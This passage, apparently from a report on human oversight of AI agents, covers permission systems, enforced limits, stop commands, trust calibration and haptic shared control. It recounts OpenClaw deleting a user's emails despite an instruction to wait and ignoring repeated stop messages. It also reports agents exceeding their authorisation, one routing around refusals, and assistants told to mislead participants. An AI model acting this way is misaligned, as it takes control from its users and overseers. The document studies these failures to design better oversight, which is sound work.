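An AI can ask in advance only about actions that nobody can reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete freely, and the user reviews the net result in one batch. The system still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password, because reading can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it made 0.4 requests per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and about as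 many tasks succeeded.

They also tested 11 commands with hidden destructive effects. After the system listed the changed files, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, leaving the user to catch it in the final review. The projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, the list of changes could become too long to read, and the attention problem would return at the end of the task.

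The email agent needs no approval to label or draft messages because the worker can undo both. It can archive messages instead of permanently deleting them. The worker can't undo a sent message, but a ten-minute delay before sending would give them a chance to cancel. Yan suggests a similar countdown for reversible actions. Like the countdown on the naval boats, it lets the action go ahead if no one responds, so it suits a calendar change better than a refund.

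### Asking less often

The other way is to let a model answer most of the requests. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. In its earlier tests, the classifier that reviews actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

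A good screen also achieves little if people approve what it refers to them. In Yan's experiment, the automated reviewer referred every case of overreach to participants, who allowed 46% of them. When an action has no legitimate use in the task, banning it is safer than asking for approval again. For other actions, narrower rules would probably help, such as letting the AI message one named colleague but requiring it to ask before messaging anyone new.

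Salerno and colleagues warn against deriving such rules from past behaviour, because someone who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or running late. The software can reasonably suggest a rule after repeated approvals, as Yan proposes, if the person confirms it separately and can see what it will cover.

People may also give more thought to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been matters of taste rather than safety, and the agent may not keep to a plan once it is approved. But the higher rate suggests that people are willing to say no when asked about work they care about.

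A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limit set by the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the worker stops the email agent from attaching the customer list to a message, the agent may reasonably try a smaller attachment, unless the worker can also tell it that the list must not leave the company.

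## How the human redirects, stops and corrects the AI

The safety researcher in Yan's example was Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment research at Meta. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. It ran on her Mac mini and took instructions from a messaging app on her phone. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages in bulk without asking.

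The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident, with a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its notes to itself read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The word "trash" appears in the agent's notes, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover many of them.

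Yue said the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was too large. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When it reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue's instruction was lost in that step. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that she called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

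Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but it is a poor explanation for why the agent ignored three later messages, which were only seconds or minutes old.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue's instruction reached the model as text among a great many emails. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing else in the system enforced this one. An enforced limit, by contrast, is code or an account setting that blocks an action whatever the model has read, forgotten or concluded. If Yue had given the agent a login that could read mail but not delete it, any attempt to delete mail would have failed with an error message, even if the agent had lost her instruction.

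OpenClaw's security documentation makes the same distinction. It describes written guardrails as "soft guidance only" and leaves enforcement to mechanisms such as tool restrictions and approval requests. The owner can block all shell commands, allow only listed ones or allow everything, and can separately choose when the software must ask for approval. As of May 2026, the default was to allow everything and never ask. The developers describe this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted owner. Under this default, a new user who types "confirm before acting" and changes no settings is protected only by soft guidance.

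The agent must also be unable to lift the limit. For example, an agent cannot use OpenClaw's configuration tool to change the two settings that govern shell commands. The limit also has to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. If a single program both searches and deletes mail, a rule that allows the program allows both.

Yan built a more selective version, software that sits between the agent and its tools and sorts the tools by what they can do, such as deleting or spending. When several rules apply, the software applies the strictest, and when the classifier fails or is unsure, it asks the user. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the classifier's main label agreed with human judges 90% of the time, so a mislabeled deletion tool could escape the rules on deletion. Enforced limits do fail, but an engineer can look for this kind of failure before giving the agent a real inbox.

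After the incident, OpenClaw told Yue she had a "right to be upset" and saved her request as a permanent rule in a memory file. Text in that file survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to forget it, but the rule is still an instruction that the model can fail to follow.

Stop commands can also be either kind. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software already recognised a plain "stop", but she had written what anyone might write to a person. A test version numbered for 24 February added more stop phrases. OpenClaw (2026) lists "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" and "do not do that" among them, without mentioning Yue. The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might well reach the model as ordinary text. People shouldn't have to remember an exact phrase in an emergency, so a stop function, which some laws now require, works better as a visible button that bypasses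 the model.

Redirecting an agent is harder to enforce than stopping it. Software can end a process without understanding the task, but only the model can interpret an instruction such as "keep anything from my landlord". Some systems also make the person wait for the model to finish its response before it receives a correction. OpenClaw's September *Release notes* (2026) announce that users on certain connections can correct work in progress without that wait. When an agent is doing damage, it is safer to stop it first and explain afterwards.

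### The timing condition

Even a stop command that works can come too late. For an intervention to prevent permanent harm, four delays together have to be shorter than the time until the harm becomes irreversible:

$$t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{command}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}.$$

The system takes time to report what it is doing, and the person takes time to notice the report and decide what to do. The person's command can then take effect much later than it was sent. Yue had evidently noticed and decided by 6:01, but her command took effect only once she had reached the Mac mini.

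In an invented example, an agent is wrongly deleting 20 messages a second from an inbox of 10,000. Its report takes 2 seconds to appear, and the person takes another 6 to notice it, 4 to decide and 3 to press stop. In those 15 seconds the agent deletes $20 \times 15 = 300$ messages. If the person is away and responds after ten minutes, the whole inbox is gone, because the agent needs only 500 seconds to delete it.

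Three design changes would help. The agent could announce the deletion and wait 20 seconds before starting. It could delete in batches of 100 and continue only when the person confirms. Or it could move the messages to a bin that keeps them for 30 days.

| Design | Permanently lost if the person stops it after 15 seconds | Permanently lost if the person stops it after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | 300 | 10,000 |
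| 20-second delay | 0 | 10,000 |
| Batches of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30-day bin | 0 | 0, if the person restores them in time |

The delay helps only a person who is paying attention. If the agent deletes $r$ messages a second, the person takes $T$ seconds to stop it and the delay is $d$ seconds, the loss is

$$L = r \times \max(0,\; T - d),$$

up to the size of the inbox. A 10-second delay would have cut the 300 lost messages to 100.

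Batches limit the loss, however slowly the person reacts. But clearing the inbox then takes 100 confirmations, which brings back approval fatigue.

The bin is the best of the three here because it gives the person weeks instead of seconds to reverse a mistake, without asking them anything. It works only if the agent cannot empty the bin, someone discovers the mistake within 30 days, and the person has a list of what the agent moved, since the bin will also contain items that belong there. Undo also doesn't help with a refund offer that a customer has already read.

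### Haptic shared control

Steering through a bend can't be undone afterwards, but engineers can shorten the delays in correcting it by keeping the person's hands on the controls. In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the human and the machine both push on the same steering wheel or stick. The person feels the machine's force, and the machine measures the person's. A motor nudges the wheel towards the path the software has selected, and drivers can let it turn if they agree or push back if they don't.

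In a simple version, the motor acts like a spring. If the wheel is at angle $\theta$ and the machine prefers angle $\theta_m$, the motor applies a torque of

$$\tau = K(\theta_m - \theta),$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the spring. Leaving aside the other forces on the wheel, a driver who wants to hold a different angle has to supply an equal torque in the opposite direction. If $K$ is small, the machine is only making a suggestion. If $K$ is very large, the driver cannot overcome it and has lost control. Designers can therefore shift authority by degrees.

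The driver can feel what the AI is doing through the steering wheel and correct it with the same wheel, without having to read a message or find a button. In Norman's case of the leaking airliner, a pilot with both hands on the control wheel would have been more likely to notice the autopilot's corrections.

*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2012) reviewed experiments and found that the technique made vehicle control faster and more accurate, with less effort and less demand on the driver's eyes. These benefits were short-term. The review found little evidence about long-term use, when drivers might come to depend on the system or lose their skill.

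Later experiments found some drawbacks. *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that acted only when the car strayed too far, testing 32 people in a driving simulator. Both kinds prevented large errors. Drivers steered more accurately with continuous guidance and were more satisfied with it, but when the researchers switched it off without warning, their steering briefly got worse. Guidance that acted only at the limits had no such aftereffect.

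Drivers may also respond to the extra safety by driving faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does Haptic Steering Guidance Instigate Speeding?*, had 24 people drive a simulated car down a narrow lane between cones. With continuous guidance they drove about 7 km/h faster on average than without it. The effect disappeared when the guidance faded out at high speed or acted only near the edge of the lane, so designers can counter it. These are simulator studies, so they don't show how drivers would behave after a year on real roads.

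The usual alternative is for the car to drive itself until it reaches its limits and then hand control to the driver. *"Take over!"* (Gold et al., 2013) compared warnings 5 and 7 seconds ahead of a hazard. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. People would presumably hurry in an emergency, but a warning that suits the average driver will leave slower drivers without enough time.

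Haptic shared control avoids that sudden jump from no involvement to full control while the guidance works. If the guidance fails, the driver still faces a small handover, as the aftereffects show. The driver also has to keep steering, so the system doesn't suit people who want to read during the drive. It is also hard to apply to office work, where the nearest equivalent is probably a draft that the worker and the email agent can both edit as it is being written. That would work for a single delicate email, such as an apology, but a worker couldn't follow forty drafts that way.

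### Do people want control over an AI teammate?

A control does little good if people dislike using it. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied what people think of controlling an AI partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where the person and the AI work together to cook onion soup, plate it and deliver it.

The researchers trained the partner by rewarding it for what it did, and added adjustable rewards for particular chores. In simplified form, its reward at each step was

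$$r = R + \sum_k \omega_k c_k,$$

where $R$ is the reward for soups the team delivers, $c_k$ is 1 if the partner does chore $k$ at that step and 0 otherwise, and $\omega_k$ is the weight on that chore. The weights changed at random from one training game to the next, and the partner could see them, so it learned to behave differently under different weights. Afterwards a person could set a weight to 1 ("encourage"), 0 ("neutral") or −1 ("discourage").

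In the first experiment, participants could not see these controls, which were all set to neutral. Each of the 59 participants compared the adjustable partner with one that had trained only by playing with itself. Teams with the adjustable partner delivered more soups in four of the five kitchens, and participants mostly preferred it in those four. So building in the controls doesn't necessarily make a partner worse.

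In the second experiment, 116 participants played with three versions of the adjustable partner. They could choose the settings of one, see but not change the settings of another, and neither see nor change those of the third. After each round they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. With the team's score held constant, people rated the partner with visible, fixed settings 1.76 points more predictable than the one with hidden settings, but not reliably more effective or enjoyable. They rated the partner they could control higher than the one with hidden settings by 2.09 points for predictability, 1.55 for effectiveness and 1.39 for enjoyment. When participants picked a partner for a final round, most chose the one they could control.

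People also rated a partner lower when it seemed to ignore its settings, and the drop in effectiveness and enjoyment ratings was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves. An unreliable control may therefore annoy people more than a fixed one. In three of the kitchens, participants tended to encourage one chore and discourage the other even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for a partner they can predict.

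The experiment measured low-stakes preferences. Participants chose the settings before each round and could not change them until it was over, so they had prior control but no way to redirect or stop the partner. The main result is also worrying. People judged the controllable partner more effective at the same score, which suggests that having a control can improve someone's opinion of a system without improving the work.

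### Correcting the system afterwards

Sometimes the person discovers a mistake only after the work is finished, and then has to repair the damage, find the cause and prevent a repeat. Each task needs different information. To restore deleted messages, Yue would need a list of them with their original locations. To find the cause, an investigator would need the original instruction, the compressed version that the model worked from after compaction, and every command with its time and result. A log of the deletions alone would not show that the instruction had disappeared before the messages did.

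OpenClaw keeps transcripts of its sessions on the owner's computer. An agent with free use of that computer might be able to alter them, so a copy should be kept where the agent cannot change it. Any account an agent gives of itself, including an apology, is much weaker evidence than a transcript.

Reviewing by cause is also more useful than correcting one case at a time. Suppose the worker finds that the email agent has offered a refund for a parcel the customer had returned. Cancelling that refund fixes one case, but if the log records which rule the agent applied to each message, the worker can find every other refund made under the same rule and then change the rule.

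Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, wants such records for accountability as well. Speaking about the inbox incident at an industry congress in Barcelona, she used the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong, and called for an end-to-end audit to establish what happened and who is responsible (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Yue took the blame herself. An audit would also have to consider the developers who made never asking the default, if that default applied at the time.

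The correction may therefore belong with someone other than the user. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, propose a "creation-feedback loop" that adjusts a system throughout its life. It consists of four loops, one inside another:

- governance, where legislators and others set laws and principles;
- design, where developers decide how humans and AI will share control;
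- configuration, where users set limits for a particular mission;
- operation, where people and the system do the work.

Each loop sets the conditions for the loops inside it, and people can revisit any of them in light of experience in operation. Before a system goes into use, a team that includes lawyers, ethicists, engineers and military users assesses what unintended harm the system could do, states the goals and values that apply, and may turn these into a mathematical model of harm for the system to follow. The team then tests the system, for example in simulation, and decides whether people have meaningful control. It repeats this check periodically.

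In this scheme, killing the processes during the inbox incident was a correction in operation, the permanent memory rule was a correction in configuration, and the longer list of stop phrases was a correction in design. A company rule about which accounts an agent may access would belong to governance. The outer loops are slower but protect more people than Yue's memory rule, which helps only Yue.

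Elands and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined attack on a UN compound. Small drones carrying grenades approach while refugees are walking towards the gate. The commander uses live pictures from her own drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above people. Then the pictures stop, but her counter-drone system still receives data from her drone, so she switches the system to automatic. Its designers built it not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. Next, refugees report rocket vehicles gathering in their village, and she must decide whether to stop countering the attack and send her drone to look at them.

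Elands and colleagues say that a human must take over when the system's goals and model of the world do not cover the situation. But in their invented scenario, the commander switched to automatic control because she could no longer see the refugees, so taking over would mean deciding without seeing them. Updating the model after the battle could help the next commander, but this one needs a fallback prepared beforehand or a second way to see the ground. The proposal is a position paper, and its developers describe the method as still heavily under research. They also acknowledge that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team includes everyone it should.

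## Trust calibration: matching reliance to reliability

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an AI to what the AI can do in the situation at hand. To judge whether it is wise to switch her counter-drone system to automatic, the commander in Elands and colleagues' imagined battle needs to know how well the system works when she cannot see the refugees.

In *Trust in automation*, the standard account, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust that exceeds a system's capabilities leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of a system's capabilities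 leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefits.

### Resolution and specificity

Trust that matches an agent's average accuracy can still mislead a worker about which replies to check. Suppose the email agent handles 98% of delivery questions correctly but only 60% of messages about returned parcels, and delivery questions make up four-fifths of the mail and returned parcels the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 90%. A worker who expects 90% accuracy on every message will check too many of the delivery replies and too few of the replies about returned parcels.

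Lee and See would say this worker's trust lacks functional specificity, because the worker trusts the system as a whole and doesn't judge each function separately. Trust can also lack temporal specificity, meaning it reflects long-term performance but not what the system can do now. If the carrier's website goes down for an afternoon, the agent's answers about deliveries will get worse, and the worker should trust them less during the outage.

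A third property, resolution, is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an update cut the agent's accuracy from 95% to 60% but the accuracy the worker expected fell only from 90% to 85%, the worker's trust would have poor resolution.

People struggle with specificity, or trusting each machine according to its own reliability. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, De Visser, Momen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants supervised four simulated drones. When one drone was only 70% reliable, people trusted the other three less and checked them more often, even though those three made no mistakes. Participants who received extra information about the drones were better calibrated, but the faulty drone still reduced their trust in the others.

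### Four outcomes

When an AI gives advice, the person can follow right advice, reject right advice, follow wrong advice or reject wrong advice. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, call the two mistakes "bad intervention" (rejecting right advice) and "missed intervention" (following wrong advice). Each has a rate:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong advice followed}}{\text{all wrong advice}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right advice rejected}}{\text{all right advice}}.$$

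In an invented example, the triage assistant answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients: does this patient need a doctor immediately? It is right about 80 and wrong about 20. A clinician who rejects its answer chooses the opposite one, which is right only when the assistant is wrong. The table compares three clinicians.

| | Follows all 100 | Follows 80, chosen at random | Follows 80, chosen with some skill |
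|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 68 | 84 |

The second clinician follows the assistant exactly as often as it is right, yet does worse than the one who always follows it. Matching the overall rate helps only if the clinician rejects the advice that is wrong. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overruling the AI improves results only if more than half of the rejected advice is wrong. The third clinician just meets this condition, since 12 of the 20 recommendations they reject are wrong. In a real emergency department the mistakes are not equally serious, so a clinician might reasonably overrule a "no" on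 much weaker grounds than a "yes".

### Measuring trust

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it or by watching what they do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) does both. Participants fill in a questionnaire, rating statements such as "I can trust the system" from 1 to 7, and the study also looks for signs of over-reliance in their on-screen behaviour, such as copying and pasting. Other behavioural measures count how often people accept advice, check it, or replace their own answer with the AI's. Counting replaced answers is especially useful because someone who agreed with the AI from the start may not have relied on it.

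The two kinds of measure can disagree. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an assistant built on a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, a question the student had felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

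| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Persuaded on the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students were as easy to persuade after four wrong answers from the assistant as after four right ones. But when asked in a questionnaire how often the assistant had been wrong, students with the always-wrong assistant gave an average rating of 4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. They seem to have been somewhat aware of the errors without acting on them. Jones and colleagues suggest that this awareness may have been too weak to affect behaviour, or that students judged the assistant afterwards by how often they had followed it.

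*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example of this gap, a 1994 study in which information about a system improved people's estimates of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. Even more oddly, Lee and See report that people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to predict complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%.

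Lee and See's theory explains why people's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it. Beliefs about the system shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but other factors can change what they actually do. The person may have no time to check, may doubt their own ability, or may find the system more trouble than it is worth. Behaviour is therefore better evidence than a questionnaire of whether someone relies on an AI appropriately, though a questionnaire can help to explain why they don't.

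Questionnaires can also show what people have misunderstood. Lee and See say trust rests on how well a system performs, how it works and what its designers intended it to do. Students who received feedback could tell that the always-wrong assistant performed badly, but they rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead them as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7.

### Confidence displays

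Cancro and colleagues point out that people who know an AI was right in 99% of tests still cannot tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred where it is wrong, or whether the case resembles the tests at all. A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct, so that people can follow the high-confidence answers and check the others.

Showing people an AI's confidence works best if it matches the AI's real accuracy, which it often doesn't. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for the difference. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI judged to have the most dots, along with its confidence score. They decided whether the AI was right, then found out if it was. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the score could help them decide.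 For some participants the AI was overconfident, and an answer with a score of 70% was more likely to be wrong than right.

Early on, participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers (over-reliance). By the last ten of the 50 trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and rejected 8% of its right ones (under-reliance).

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI displays confidence $c$, the person's estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right is given by

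$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The number $b$ is the person's baseline trust, and $w$, which controls resolution in this model, is how strongly they respond to the score. At the start, $b$ averaged about 0.60 and $w$ about 0.69. Someone with those values would take a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right, and a score of 10% to mean 29%, so they initially overtrust the AI when it is unsure. After each trial, both numbers shift in proportion to how wrong the person's estimate was. For example, an unexpected failure lowers $b$, and a run of confident failures lowers $w$ as well.

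In the group whose AI was more often right when its confidence was low, 44% of people never properly learned to reverse the signal, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The task was unusually easy to learn from, because every judgement got immediate feedback and someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. The email worker would see few such clear signals.

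Language models can express confidence in words as well as numbers, and they tend to sound too sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people follow them too readily as a result. Better-calibrated confidence scores may not be enough, because people can ignore them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

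### Explanations

An explanation should let people compare the AI's reasons with what they know. RoboLeader's reasons helped participants, who could check them against a commander's messages. When people can't check the reasons, an explanation may only make the answer more persuasive.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment, with 420 students, shows how large that effect can be. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a line saying that the wrong answer was correct, with no reasons. Others could discuss the question with the assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant persuaded 17% of the students who saw only the line and 42% of those who could discuss the question, so being able to hear reasons and ask questions more than doubled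 over-reliance.

The model was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to invent facts, so the result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. But an honest model can still argue fluently for a mistaken answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people saw language models' explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

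People can partly resist a bad argument when they know something about the subject. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, students felt sure of their answer to the first question, and an assistant that disagreed persuaded 84% of them when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the last question, where they felt unsure, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right. Explanations therefore probably help most when the person could almost have answered alone, and least when people most want an AI. For the email worker, a link to the payment record would be a better explanation than a paragraph of reasoning.

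### Cues when trust looks wrong

A system can also try to correct a person's trust directly. It estimates how much the person trusts it, compares this with its own reliability, and sends a cue if the two differ. The cue can be a warning to reduce trust that looks too high, or an apology or reassurance to repair trust that looks too low.

The system cannot observe trust, so it has to infer it. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, describe a model by Guo and Yang that does so from the system's successes $s$ and failures $f$. In simplified form, it estimates trust as

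$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 + w_s s, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + w_f f,$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ describe the person's starting attitude, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ are how heavily successes and failures weigh with them. Suppose a worker starts neutral, with $\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$, and failures count twice as much as successes. After eight successes and two failures, estimated trust is $9/(9+5) = 0.64$. The agent was right 80% of the time, so the worker trusts it too little and the system should send a reassuring cue.

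Perkins and colleagues tested cues in an online search-and-rescue game. After each of ten rounds, players decided whether to add a robot's finds to the team's score before seeing what it had found. One robot gained points in every round, but when it began to report trouble identifying targets, the number of players who accepted its finds dropped from 23 to 13. Another lost points in every round, but when it apologised and promised to do better, the number rose from 10 to 18.

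The researchers tested whether cues could shift players' trust regardless of the robot's record. Both cues briefly moved trust away from the robot's real performance, but players ignored them after two rounds. These preliminary results came from small groups and predate today's language models, but the danger that cues will mislead people has probably grown, because a language model can produce a convincing apology at any time. A cue improves calibration only if the system's estimate of its own reliability is correct. De Visser and colleagues note that recent reviews found that dampening, repair and explanation are not always effective.

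### Training with feedback

Training aims to give people a realistic picture of the AI before they depend on it. The benefit seems to come from finding out whether the AI was right, rather than from practice alone. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students got no feedback, and four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong did not make them harder to persuade.

Their third experiment assigned feedback at random. Among students who held conversations and received feedback, the assistant persuaded 21% of those who had seen it fail four times and 67% of those who had seen it succeed four times. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the assistant's last answer was always wrong, all four figures measure over-reliance.

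Feedback therefore helped people who had seen failures, but those who had seen only successes later followed the wrong answer more often than anyone else. A practice session that uses only old mail the email agent handles well may leave the worker worse prepared for its mistakes. The session should include messages about returned parcels, which the agent gets wrong, and show the worker the correct outcome after each message.

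Even then, training doesn't fully protect people. In the first experiment, the assistant still persuaded 61% of students after they had watched it fail four times in a row, though they were unsure of their answer and about 40% might have switched by chance. The experiments also took each student less than about an hour and used puzzles with definite answers. In an office, feedback may take weeks or never come.

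### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another method is to have the person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They can then compare the two, and should notice disagreements they might otherwise miss. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which a broader kind of prompt, designed to make people think before they decide, reduced over-reliance.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that deciding before consulting an assistant is weak protection by itself. Every student had recorded an answer before talking to the assistant, yet in the first experiment it still talked 79% of them out of that answer on the final question. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much worse students would have done in that case.

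In the second experiment, each extra ten points of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of being persuaded to change it by about a quarter. A system could ask people for their confidence along with their answer, and require a second check when someone with little confidence is about to change their answer in an important case. Recording the first answer also makes it possible to calculate over-reliance later, which is difficult if the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start.

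The method takes time and can lead people to rely on the AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A firm first answer might give them another reason to ignore the AI. To rely on AI sensibly, people need to know how reliable they are themselves, as well as how reliable the AI is.

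### Calibration over time and in both directions

Most of these experiments last an hour or less, but a worker may use the same agent for years. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, propose a framework for trust in lasting teams. They divide the work into performance episodes, each with a goal and a result. The people, the technology and the setting affect how the team works together in an episode. This affects trust and the result, which in turn affect the next episode. For the email agent, an episode might be handling a day's complaints, from the first message to the worker's review.

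In the CHAI-T framework, much of the calibration happens during team monitoring, when members watch each other for errors. McGrath and colleagues expect close monitoring and explanations to matter most early on and less once the team is established. No experiment has tested the theory yet, and that expectation looks risky if a vendor's update changes the AI.

If an updated agent gets 5% of its replies wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ replies contains no errors is $0.95^n$. For 20 replies this chance is 36%, so finding no errors in a sample of that size is weak evidence that the agent's error rate is below 5%. The worker would have to check 59 replies to bring the chance of seeing no errors below 5%.

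Initial trust also varies with the type of system. McGrath and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to start with low trust in robots and gain it, while trust in AI without a body starts high and falls. Jones and colleagues found the second pattern too. Students trusted the assistant from the first question and changed their minds only when feedback showed that it was wrong, although the researchers had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. Users may therefore need to check a new AI teammate more at the beginning than they feel inclined to.

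Calibration may require raising trust as well as lowering it. De Visser and colleagues also want the human and the AI to adjust to each other. They propose that each helpful act adds to the "relationship equity" between teammates and each harmful act subtracts from it, which affects how much each later relies on the other. For instance, if the worker approved the last thirty drafts within two seconds each, the email agent might hold the riskier drafts until morning. Adjusting the timing this way seems useful, but an agent that gave less weight to a worker's instructions because it rated the worker as unreliable would be taking control away from them.

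Verhagen also reports first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with the agent. This may be because they see more of what the agent can and cannot do than people who only receive its results.

### Is better information enough?

Perfect calibration would not guarantee good results. A 2021 paper by Erin Chiou and John D. Lee (of Lee and See), quoted by the National Academies committee, argues that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. Suppose the triage assistant is wrong about 20 patients in 100 and the clinician would be wrong about the same 20. Knowing exactly when to distrust the assistant would not help, because the clinician has no better answer. If the clinician would be right about 15 of the 20, perfect calibration would raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to 95. A person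 can also reasonably rely on an AI that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important.

Chiou makes a broader objection in a later paper, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, written with Jessica R. Lee (a different Lee). Most work on trust treats the person as a processor of information and looks for the right facts to show at the right time. Chiou and Lee argue that this is too narrow for complex work, where people often have to make hard decisions however much they know. More information can tire people until they hand the decision, and the feeling of responsibility for it, to the machine. Trust also depends on how the machine responds to them.

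Chiou and Lee call the missing quality responsivity, the ability to anticipate what would be useful in a situation and provide it. They propose five criteria:

- Ability: the machine has the information, time and tools that the task requires, and promptly tells the person when it does not.
- Human-centred: it anticipates the person's needs and preferences, and acts or alerts them when they miss a signal.
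- Collaboration: it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative only when that suits the situation.
- Contextualisation: the machine keeps track of changes in its surroundings, in the feedback it receives and in its own capabilities.
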